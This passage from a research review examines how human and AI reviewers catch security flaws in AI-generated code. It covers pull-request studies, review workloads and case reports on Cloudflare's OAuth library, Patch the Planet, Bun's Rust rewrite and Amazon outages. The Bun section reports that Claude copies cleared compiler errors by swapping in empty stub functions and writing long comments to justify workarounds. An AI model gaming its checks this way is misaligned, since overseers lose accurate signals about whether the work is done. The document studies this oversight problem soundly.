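|---|---|---|
| Agents, security | 61.5% | 3.9 hours |
| Agents, other | 77.3% | 7 minutes |
| Humans, security | 79.2% | 7.0 hours |
| Humans, other | 83.5% | 4.4 hours |

The gap between security work and other work is 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for humans. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers give agents' security changes extra scrutiny, but the results for individual agents suggest a different explanation.

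| Agent | Security requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% |

No single agent has a gap as large as the overall one. Codex opened about two thirds of all the requests but less than a quarter of the security-related ones, and developers merged most of its work of either kind. If the non-security requests had come from the five agents in the same proportions as the security requests, developers would have merged about 64% of them, and the gap would be only three or four points, about the same as for humans. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, but it leaves little evidence that developers are especially suspicious of agents' security work.

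Siddiq and colleagues' own comparison by length of description supports the same conclusion. When the description had fewer than 70 words, maintainers merged about 85% of both security requests and other requests. For longer descriptions, they merged 53% of security requests and 60% of the others. Agents' security requests received more comments than their other requests, 2.5 on average compared with 1.0, but they also changed twice as many files.

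The waiting times are harder to interpret. Agents' security changes closed sooner than humans' did, and half of those from Codex closed within about four minutes, which is only long enough to check a tiny change. But the developer may have read the code before opening the pull request, and the record wouldn't show that.

### Reasons for rejection

In Rabbi and colleagues' study, two researchers read the discussions of all 219 rejected requests in the dataset. Nobody had given a reason in 38.8% of cases, and another 12.3% had closed after inactivity, often automatically. About half the rejections therefore had no recorded judgement of the code.

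When maintainers gave a reason, the most common was that the change introduced bugs or broke existing interfaces (10.5% of all rejections). Others were poor design (5.9%), no added value (5.5%), failed or missing tests (4.1%), code style (3.7%) and distrust of AI-written code (1.8%). None of the 14 categories is specific to security, although security objections may be included under bugs or design.

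Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 of the 675 requests, the change triggered at least one new alert. Their figures for each agent allow a comparison by outcome:

| Outcome | Requests | With a new Semgrep alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Maintainers merged changes with a new alert about as often as changes without one. Firouzi and Ghafari's audit found that about half of Semgrep's alerts were false, so many of these may have been false too, and Semgrep also misses many flaws. But if even some of the alerts pointed to real flaws and reviewers were catching them, changes with alerts should have been merged less often. This is a good reason not to use acceptance as a measure of security.

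About half of the 853 alerts came from 15 rejected Copilot requests, so counting alerts instead of requests would have given the opposite impression. Most of those alerts concerned regular expressions (text-search patterns) that an attacker could make extremely slow.

### What reviewers of Chromium OS missed

To find out which flaws reviewers miss, researchers need reviews of code that definitely had a flaw. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected 890 such reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. In 516 of them, a reviewer had pointed out a security flaw and the programmer had acknowledged or fixed it. In the other 374, reviewers had approved code that later turned out to have a security flaw. The researchers found these by tracing security bugs that the project had fixed back through the code's history to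 the changes that introduced them.

The two groups, of 516 and 374, can't be used to calculate a detection rate because the researchers collected them separately. They are more useful for comparing types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function (CWE-676) | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource (CWE-404) | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition, where the order of simultaneous operations matters (CWE-362) | 73 | 10 |
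| Incorrect calculation (CWE-682) | 65 | 17 |
| Poor validation of input (CWE-20) | 9 | 72 |
| Poor access control (CWE-284) | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry (CWE-672) | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers tended to catch flaws that they could recognise from a few lines, such as a call to strcpy, and to miss those that depended on running the program or understanding more of it. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a single function whether a user should be allowed to open a file. Coding agents also have trouble with access rules like this, so human review may be least effective for the parts of generated code that need it most.

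The contrast is probably exaggerated. Paul and colleagues found the caught flaws by searching comments for words such as "strcpy" and "race", which is more likely to find flaws with an obvious name. They took the missed flaws from the project's list of security bugs, and some of the caught flaws might never have become serious enough to be listed there.

They also modelled how features of each review related to whether reviewers caught a flaw. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch one when the change was a bug fix, when they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, and when the review took longer. But finding a flaw also makes a review longer, because the programmer has to fix it, so the link with review time doesn't show that extra time would help.

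Reviewers who had done more reviews in total missed more flaws. They may have been busier or reviewed harder changes, and the data can't separate these explanations from a real effect of experience. The reviews date from 2011 to 2019, so people wrote the code.

### Whether AI reviewers' comments lead to changes

Many teams now have a language model comment on each pull request. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) examined whether developers acted on such comments. They studied 16 AI review tools that run automatically on GitHub. Only four had produced enough comments for a detailed comparison, which covered 4,486 AI comments and 1,166 human comments from the same 51 projects.

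Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments led to a change in the code, compared with 60% of the human comments. The rates were higher for the two tools that commented on specific lines (6.5% and 19.2%) than for the two that commented on a whole file (0.9% and 4.2%). Short comments and comments that included code were more likely to lead to a change. With the most popular tool, 40% of the comments contained no specific suggestion.

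Language models also judged whether developers had followed each comment, and they were right about 91% of the time on a human-labelled sample. That is accurate enough for a difference this large. The tools mostly used OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and current tools may do much better.

The comments covered every kind of problem, not just security. The 60% shows that developers paid much more attention to human reviewers than to the best AI tool, perhaps partly because a human reviewer can refuse to approve the change. It doesn't mean that human reviewers were right three times as often, because a developer can make a needless change to satisfy a reviewer or ignore a correct warning.

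### A company that doubled its pull requests

The strongest record of how generated code affects reviewers comes from one software company. Its chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which the paper does not name, allowed the results to be published. It put no limit on developers' use of commercial AI tools.

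By the end of the period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

AI may not have caused the whole increase, though reviewers had the same amount of work whatever the cause. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times, and two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates.

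| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the baseline, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, but these approvals look the same in the record as hasty ones.

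The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 later. If 11% of the first group and 32% of the second had no human reviewer, the number without one rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

A wider survey of repositories suggests that the decline in human attention isn't limited to AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, with or without signs of AI use.

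### What steady reversal rates leave unknown

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the week or two after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%.

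These measures are reasonable for faults that users notice. If a change breaks the login page, customers complain and a developer reverses it the same day. But software with a security flaw keeps working. For example, none of the TLS programs in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment checked the server's name, yet nobody would have had a reason to reverse them.

Even the security flaws that people find would hardly affect the overall rate of reversals. Suppose a company reverses 20 of every 1,000 changes because of ordinary faults and one because of a vulnerability. If the number of security reversals doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 2.1% to 2.2%. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

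The number of vulnerabilities can also rise while the rate per change stays steady. If one change in 100 contains a vulnerability, a team that merges 100 changes a week adds about one vulnerability a week. If the team merges 209 changes a week, it adds about two.

A company could get a better answer by taking random samples of changes from before and after the increase. Security experts would examine them without knowing when each change was made and test suspected flaws with working attacks. This would take expert time, but a few hundred changes might be enough to detect a large rise in common flaws.

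### How much time is left for each change

The effect on review time is easy to calculate:

minutes per change = 60 × weekly review hours ÷ weekly changes

A team with 50 review hours and 100 changes a week has 30 minutes to review each change. If the number of changes rises to 209 and the review hours stay the same, it has about 14 minutes. The team would need 104.5 hours a week to keep spending 30 minutes on each change.

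If changes also become longer, reviewers have even less time per line. With He and colleagues' median sizes, 30 minutes for 35 lines is 51 seconds per line, and 14 minutes for 61 lines is 14 seconds per line. Reviewers don't read every line at the same speed, and generated code may include repetitive parts that they can skim. But they would have much less time to trace, for example, where a redirect address comes from.

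The company's record doesn't show that slow review left teams with far more code but few more finished products, though this could happen in principle. When a developer started using AI, average review time rose by roughly 12%, but the number of pull requests doubled. Review didn't slow work much, partly because the company let more changes through without a human reviewer. Pull requests aren't releases, however, and He and colleagues note that their checks don't measure what the added code accomplishes. To show that review delays releases, a company would have to add reviewers to some teams but not others, ideally at random, and compare how soon their work reached customers.

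### Spending more time on risky changes

Reviewers could divide the 50 hours unequally. Suppose a fifth of the 209 changes, or 42, involve logins, payments, uploads or redirects. If reviewers spend 45 minutes on each, they will use 31.5 hours. That leaves 18.5 hours for the other 167 changes, or less than seven minutes each.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the flaws are. As an illustration, assume that a reviewer catches 30% of flaws in 14 minutes, 60% in 45 minutes and 15% in seven minutes. If *s* is the share of all flaws that are in the risky changes, then:

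share of flaws caught = 0.60 × s + 0.15 × (1 − s) = 0.15 + 0.45 × s

Spending equal time on every change catches 30% of the flaws, so the unequal plan catches more when *s* is above one third. It catches 37.5% if half of the flaws are in the risky fifth, but only 24% if the team has chosen badly and just a fifth of them are there. The same flaw can also do more damage in a payment system than in an internal report, which would justify unequal review even at a lower value of *s*.

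Rabbi and colleagues recommend separating high-risk changes from low-impact ones but did not test the idea. Siddiq and colleagues found that agents often added or extended authentication as part of a general feature, without describing the change as security work. A team that identified high-risk changes by their titles would miss these. It would be safer to identify them by the files and functions they touch, using a list that a security expert and a domain expert maintain together.

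More review time may not be enough to catch the kinds of flaws that Chromium OS reviewers usually missed. To check a change to access control, a reviewer might need to run the program as two different users, or ask the people who own the data who should see it. Extra time is most useful if the team tells reviewers how to use it.

### Smaller changes and more reviewers

Reviewers might find flaws more easily in smaller changes. Paul and colleagues' result on directories supports this. The number of directories was the strongest predictor in their model, but it was closely related to the number of files and changed lines, so the result probably reflects the overall size of a change as well as how widely it spreads.

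Maintainers accept agents' requests more often when the descriptions are short, but this is weaker evidence. They may readily approve a small change because it is simple or because it looks harmless.

Splitting changes doesn't reduce the total amount of code. If the team cut each of its 209 changes in half, reviewers would have about seven minutes for each of 418 changes, and they would have to work out the context twice. A split can also hide a flaw. One pull request might add a page that shows customers' photos, and another might add the address that leads to it. Each could look fine by itself, and only someone who considers both could see that a permission check is missing. It makes sense to separate unrelated work, such as a new feature and a clean-up of old code, but to keep a security-sensitive function together with the code that calls it.

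A team can also add reviewers, either by assigning more people to each change or by sharing the changes among more people. For the first, Paul and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of reviewers and whether they caught a flaw. This fits the concern that reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, but a second reviewer may still help, since projects may assign more people to difficult changes. Familiarity seems more important, because reviewers did better on files they had often reviewed before.

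Adding reviewers spreads the work, but each reviewer's load still rises unless the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of changes. The company studied by He and colleagues had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before and would have needed 3.1 times as many to keep the load constant. At least at first, new reviewers also lack the familiarity with particular files that seems to help.

A team that can't find more reviewers could limit how many changes it accepts. At 30 minutes per change, 50 hours of review a week is enough for 100 changes, and the other 109 would have to wait. That would protect the quality of review, but the team would give up most of the extra output it adopted AI to get.

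## Case reports and surveys

A pull request record can show that a reviewer approved a change, but rarely what the reviewer was thinking. People who have supervised generated code sometimes describe their thinking in a security advisory or on a company blog. These accounts can explain how an expert missed a particular flaw, but not how often that happens, and most of the people who write them have an interest in how the story sounds.

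### Cloudflare's OAuth library

In early 2025 Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, published a library for OAuth, the account-access system used in one of Mousavi and colleagues' tasks. Claude wrote most of the code. Kenton Varda, the engineer who started the project, was sceptical and expected to laugh at the result. Cloudflare stated in the library's README file that security experts who already knew the relevant internet standards had checked "every line" against them.

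The reviewers found plenty to improve and mostly had Claude make the changes, but this sometimes failed. In a commit message quoted by the Hacker News user infinitebattery, a Cloudflare engineer described asking Claude several times to fix a bug, getting the wrong fix each time, and then writing the change by hand. The README doesn't give the number of flaws the reviewers caught, so nobody can calculate their recall.

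Reviewers missed at least two flaws. Cloudflare disclosed the more serious one, CVE-2025-4143, on May 1, 2025. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes it. An app that uses OAuth registers the addresses where the server may send users back. When a user approves the app, the server sends the browser to one of those addresses with a short code, which the app exchanges for access. The server should check the address before it sends the code, and again when the app exchanges it. Cloudflare's library made only the second check, although the first is much more important.

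Suppose a customer has already let a calendar app use their account, and the server approves repeat requests from that app without asking. An attacker lures the customer to a web page that makes the same request in the app's name, but with the attacker's address. The server recognises the app, approves the request and sends the code to the attacker, who may then be able to impersonate the customer. The library leaves automatic approval to the applications built on it, but many applications do approve repeat requests automatically.

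This is the same type of weakness as the one in the redirect check that GPT-4o got wrong for Firouzi and Ghafari, except that here the check was missing. The advisory rates it medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *Missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), listed no exploitation on the day of disclosure. Version 0.0.5 of the library fixed the flaw.

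The second flaw concerned PKCE, an OAuth protection against stolen authorization codes. According to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), the library implemented PKCE, but an attacker could make the library skip the check.

### An expert who knew the rule

An expert who knows a security rule can still fail to notice when code breaks it. According to a note at the end of the advisory for CVE-2025-4143, the library's author knew the requirement, thought about it a lot while designing the library, and then forgot to make sure that the check was in the code.

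Varda's explanation is quite believable, although he has some reason to prefer it, since forgetting a basic rule is less embarrassing than not knowing it. The requirement is one of the best known in OAuth, and he leads the engineering of Cloudflare Workers, the platform the library runs on. If Cloudflare's description of the review is right, other experts who knew the standards also missed the gap.

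A missing check is hard to see because none of the lines is wrong. The reviewers could have read every line, as the README claims, and still missed it. The second check may have made the omission harder to notice, because someone who wondered whether the library validated redirect addresses would have found code that did. The author had also thought hard about the rule during the design, and may have felt that he had already dealt with it. The last two explanations are guesses, but they fit the Chromium OS reviews, in which reviewers often missed poor access control and poor input validation.

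A written checklist might help more here than it did in Braz and colleagues' experiment, because Cloudflare's reviewers already had the necessary knowledge and only failed to apply it in the right place. An item such as "find the line that compares the redirect address with the registered ones before the server sends the authorization code" would have made a reviewer look for that line.

A test would be even more dependable. It would register one address, request another and check that the server refuses. A commenter in an online discussion of *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* thought that the library's developers had overlooked how good language models are at writing tests. The expert would then state the rule, which Varda could certainly have done, and the test would check it in every later version.

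Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* argues for a different explanation, that generated code puts a heavy "mental load" on experts, who have to understand in detail a program that may change substantially after the next prompt. Ory also claims to have found fundamental design flaws in the library, though it considers Cloudflare's reviewers among the best in the industry. Ory sells identity software, so it benefits if developers distrust free alternatives. The mental load is plausible, but people also forget checks in code they write by hand, and a single case can't show that using Claude made this more likely.

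### Patch the Planet

Experts can also review a model's claims about code. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a project in which models search open-source software for vulnerabilities and engineers check the findings before the maintainers see them. The main accounts are Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI sells the models and Trail of Bits sells the expertise, so both companies have a commercial interest.

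In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including Python, Go and the download tool cURL. They used Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, in several ways:

- The model built a system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks for this, and the model took less than a day.
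- A set of agents took descriptions of old vulnerabilities and searched for similar mistakes in other projects. Further agents judged the results and discarded duplicates and likely false alarms before an engineer saw them.
- Codex wrote the code to run different implementations of the same standard on the same inputs. If two cryptographic libraries disagree about a certificate, for example, at least one of them may have a bug.

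Even after this filtering, the engineers still had to reproduce each problem, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates, correct the severity and help write patches. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives but doesn't give a number, so readers can't tell from the accounts how precise the models were or how much the engineers improved on them. The accounts also don't report how many wrong findings got past the engineers.

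Trail of Bits found that duplicates were the easiest problem to automate. Severity was harder, because models rated everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. The company got the best results from project-specific documents, especially when a file such as AGENTS.md listed which ones the model should read. The security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives, though Trail of Bits doesn't publish the figures.

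This is a job for people who know the project. A crash on a malformed file is a serious flaw if strangers can upload files to the program, but it may not be a vulnerability if the program only reads its administrator's own settings. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* found that AI-generated reports from other sources were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Guo and colleagues' published principles had no clear effect when coding agents read them from a similar file. Perhaps pyca's documents worked better because they described one particular project, or because judging a suspected flaw is easier than avoiding one while writing code.

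The first week produced 64 public pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged, and 51 public issue reports, 19 of which were closed with a fix. Many other reports were still private. Some of the pull requests added features or made messages clearer, so 64 is not a count of vulnerabilities.

A later, undated tally from Trail of Bits covers 72 codebases:

| Stage | Issues | Share of all issues |
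|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Confirmed, but without a patch | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, but not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |

Maintainers had merged 70% of the patches that existed, but two thirds of the issues had no patch. This supports Trail of Bits' view that finding bugs has become the easy part, and that the hard part is confirming them, judging how serious they are and fixing them. The speed of that work also depends on the maintainers. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for all eight problems within hours, while other projects now have long lists of issues to work through.

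The project also seems to have found flaws that earlier human reviewers had missed. One quoted maintainer mentions bugs that had survived several security audits and an extensive search with language models. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied maintainers are in general. Still, a model seems able to point an expert to places where other experts had looked and found nothing. In separate work, OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old memory error in the operating system OpenBSD.

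OpenAI also brought in HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other organisations, to help sort findings and coordinate disclosure. OpenAI gives no separate results for HackerOne's part, so its account is not evidence that the service works.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time and that the change added just over a million lines in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

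Nobody could have read all of that code in the time available. Reading for ten hours a day, Sumner would have had less than half a second per line. Even at a hurried 14 seconds per line, one person would need about 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Instead, two further copies of Claude reviewed every change, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it and with instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code left another library to close a connection later, but Rust would have freed the memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewing copy caught the mistake before the merge.

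Sumner worked mostly on the process. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and read the resulting guides. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. While it ran, he watched the output for problems and changed the instructions. At one point the copies of Claude were getting rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

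Before the merge, Sumner checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences and, by his account, read a lot of the code alongside the original. He doesn't say what share he read or how he chose it. He could have estimated how many mistakes remained from a random sample, but not from code he picked out of curiosity or suspicion.

Bun's test suite did much of the checking. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions, and it makes more than a million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any to make the suite pass.

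By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the original put an important step inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran the step. The Rust version would have looked faithful to a reviewer comparing the two texts, but it used a kind of assertion that is left out of the released program, so the step was left out too.

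Another regression had a more visible cause. The translation replaced a calculated size with the number 64, which a comment next to it described as a placeholder. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A person searching the new code for unfinished work might well have found the comment.

Regressions, like reversed changes, are a poor measure of security. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with Claude Code Security, another Anthropic product, and dealt with the findings. It also set up continuous fuzzing, which led to about 15 human-reviewed fixes. Sumner doesn't report how many vulnerabilities the security reviews found, and he mentions no outside audit.

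The new version was in wide use before its official release. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run on it since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased version number inside. This wide use is good evidence that the translation works in practice, but the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that it has no hidden flaws.

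Supervising the process seems to have worked well here, but the conditions were favourable. The old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could detect most differences. The developer of a new password-reset page has neither advantage. Even a perfect translation would have reproduced a missing permission check in the original code.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

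In early March 2026, an outage stopped some Amazon customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users had complained on Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

The Financial Times then obtained internal Amazon documents about a series of incidents. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and described safeguards for new uses of generative AI as not yet fully established. The Decoder, summarizing the same report, writes that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already had code review, so the new part would be a separate requirement for AI-assisted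 work.

Amazon disputes much of this. In its reply, which Fortune (2026) reported on March 12, the company denied introducing new approval requirements and described the meeting where engineers were to discuss the incidents as a routine weekly review. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

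The Financial Times also reported that someone had removed the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing cause, or somebody may have corrected a mistake. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents both versions but doesn't settle which is right. The rule's existence remains disputed, and all the press accounts of it go back to the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm it independently.

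If, as Amazon says, an engineer wrote the faulty change after reading an agent's advice, a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to it. A senior reviewer might also have missed it unless they knew that the wiki page was out of date. The approved notes in Firouzi and Ghafari's design could cause the same problem. Advice that was right when two experts approved it can become wrong when the system changes, so somebody would have to check the old notes as well as the new code.

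Even if the reported rule exists, nobody has published what the senior engineers caught, what they missed or how long they spent reviewing. The company could easily test the rule by comparing incidents per thousand changes before and after it took effect, and by counting how often the senior engineer asked for a substantive correction.

### What the work cost

The four accounts are much more precise about what the models achieved than about how much time the experts spent.

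| Case | Reported cost | Missing from the account |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's library | About five days of heavy work by Varda, and some smaller changes | The other reviewers' hours |
| Patch the Planet, first week | 25 engineers for five days | The maintainers' hours and the cost of running the models |
| Bun | One supervising engineer for 11 days, and about $165,000 of model use at list prices | Hours spent reading code, and the later work on regressions and security |
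| Amazon's reported rule | None | The senior engineers' hours |

*OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, a press report, gives the figure of 25 engineers, which is about a fifth of Trail of Bits' staff. If all of them worked the full five days, they spent 125 days of expert work on 64 public pull requests. That is about two days per pull request, or more than three for each of the 37 that maintainers had merged by then. These averages overstate the time a single fix took, because the engineers also built reusable tools and reported many problems privately. Even so, they suggest that the job as a whole still takes substantial expert time when AI is used.

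Claims about time saved are less certain, because they compare real work with work that nobody did. Sumner believes translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He adds that the team would never have done it, so the $165,000 didn't replace salaries Bun would otherwise have paid.

In a Hacker News comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Varda estimated that the OAuth library took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks, or perhaps months, by hand. Another user pointed out that the project's history showed work from late February to March 20, and suggested that AI had cut the time from two months to one. Varda, writing as kentonv, replied that he had done a large amount of work on only about five separate days and had other duties. A third developer in the discussion had built a similar server mostly by hand in about two weeks of full-time work, with some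 testing still to do.

If both recollections are right, AI saved about half the time, which is a large gain but smaller than weeks or months would suggest. Varda also called the library a nearly ideal case, because it implements a well-known standard. He had generally not found that AI saved much time on Cloudflare's own runtime, a large program that he knows well.

### What people say about their own checking

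Surveys can reach far more people than case reports, but a survey of checking habits usually relies on what people remember and will admit. The most informative answers come from studies that also measured what respondents did.

If surveyed, many participants in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment could honestly have said that they check AI-generated code with extra care, although their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading.

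The developers studied by Mousavi and colleagues seldom doubted that their programs were secure, but none of the programs was fully secure. Asking developers whether they check their code for security therefore does not measure whether they find the flaws. Cloudflare's engineers could also have said that they checked their code, with better reason than most developers.

Honest survey answers can also conflict with company records, because surveys usually count people and records count changes. Suppose 90 developers in a company check all their AI-generated code and submit five changes a week each, while another ten check nothing and submit 50 each. In a survey, 90% of developers would say they always check, but 500 of the 950 changes recorded each week, or 53%, would be unchecked. Real companies are probably less extreme, but a few very productive people can have a large effect, as they may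 have had in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

The word "review" is also ambiguous. A developer who reads an agent's code before opening a pull request may count that as a review, but the record shows only whether a second person looked at it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some developers whose pull requests had no human reviewer may have read every line first. This is still a weaker safeguard than review by a second person, because a developer who misunderstood something when requesting the code is likely to misunderstand it when reading the code too.

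People may also give the answer that sounds responsible. Few engineers would like to tell their employer that they approve code without reading it, and automation bias makes the problem harder to report, since people who trust a machine too much don't usually realise it. A company that sells code-checking tools, by contrast, benefits from alarming answers because they help its sales. Its survey could still be accurate, but readers would need to know who took part, how the company found them and exactly what it asked. "Do you ever merge AI-generated code without a full review?" will get many more worrying answers than "Do you usually review AI-generated code?", even from the same people.

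A better survey would ask developers about one recent change instead of their general habits. Researchers could randomly pick an AI-assisted change that each developer approved the previous day, and ask how many minutes they spent on it, which parts they read and whether they ran the code. They could then compare the answers with the times and comments in the pull request, and have a security expert review some of the same changes. That would show how far developers overstate their checking, and how many flaws they miss even when they describe it accurately.
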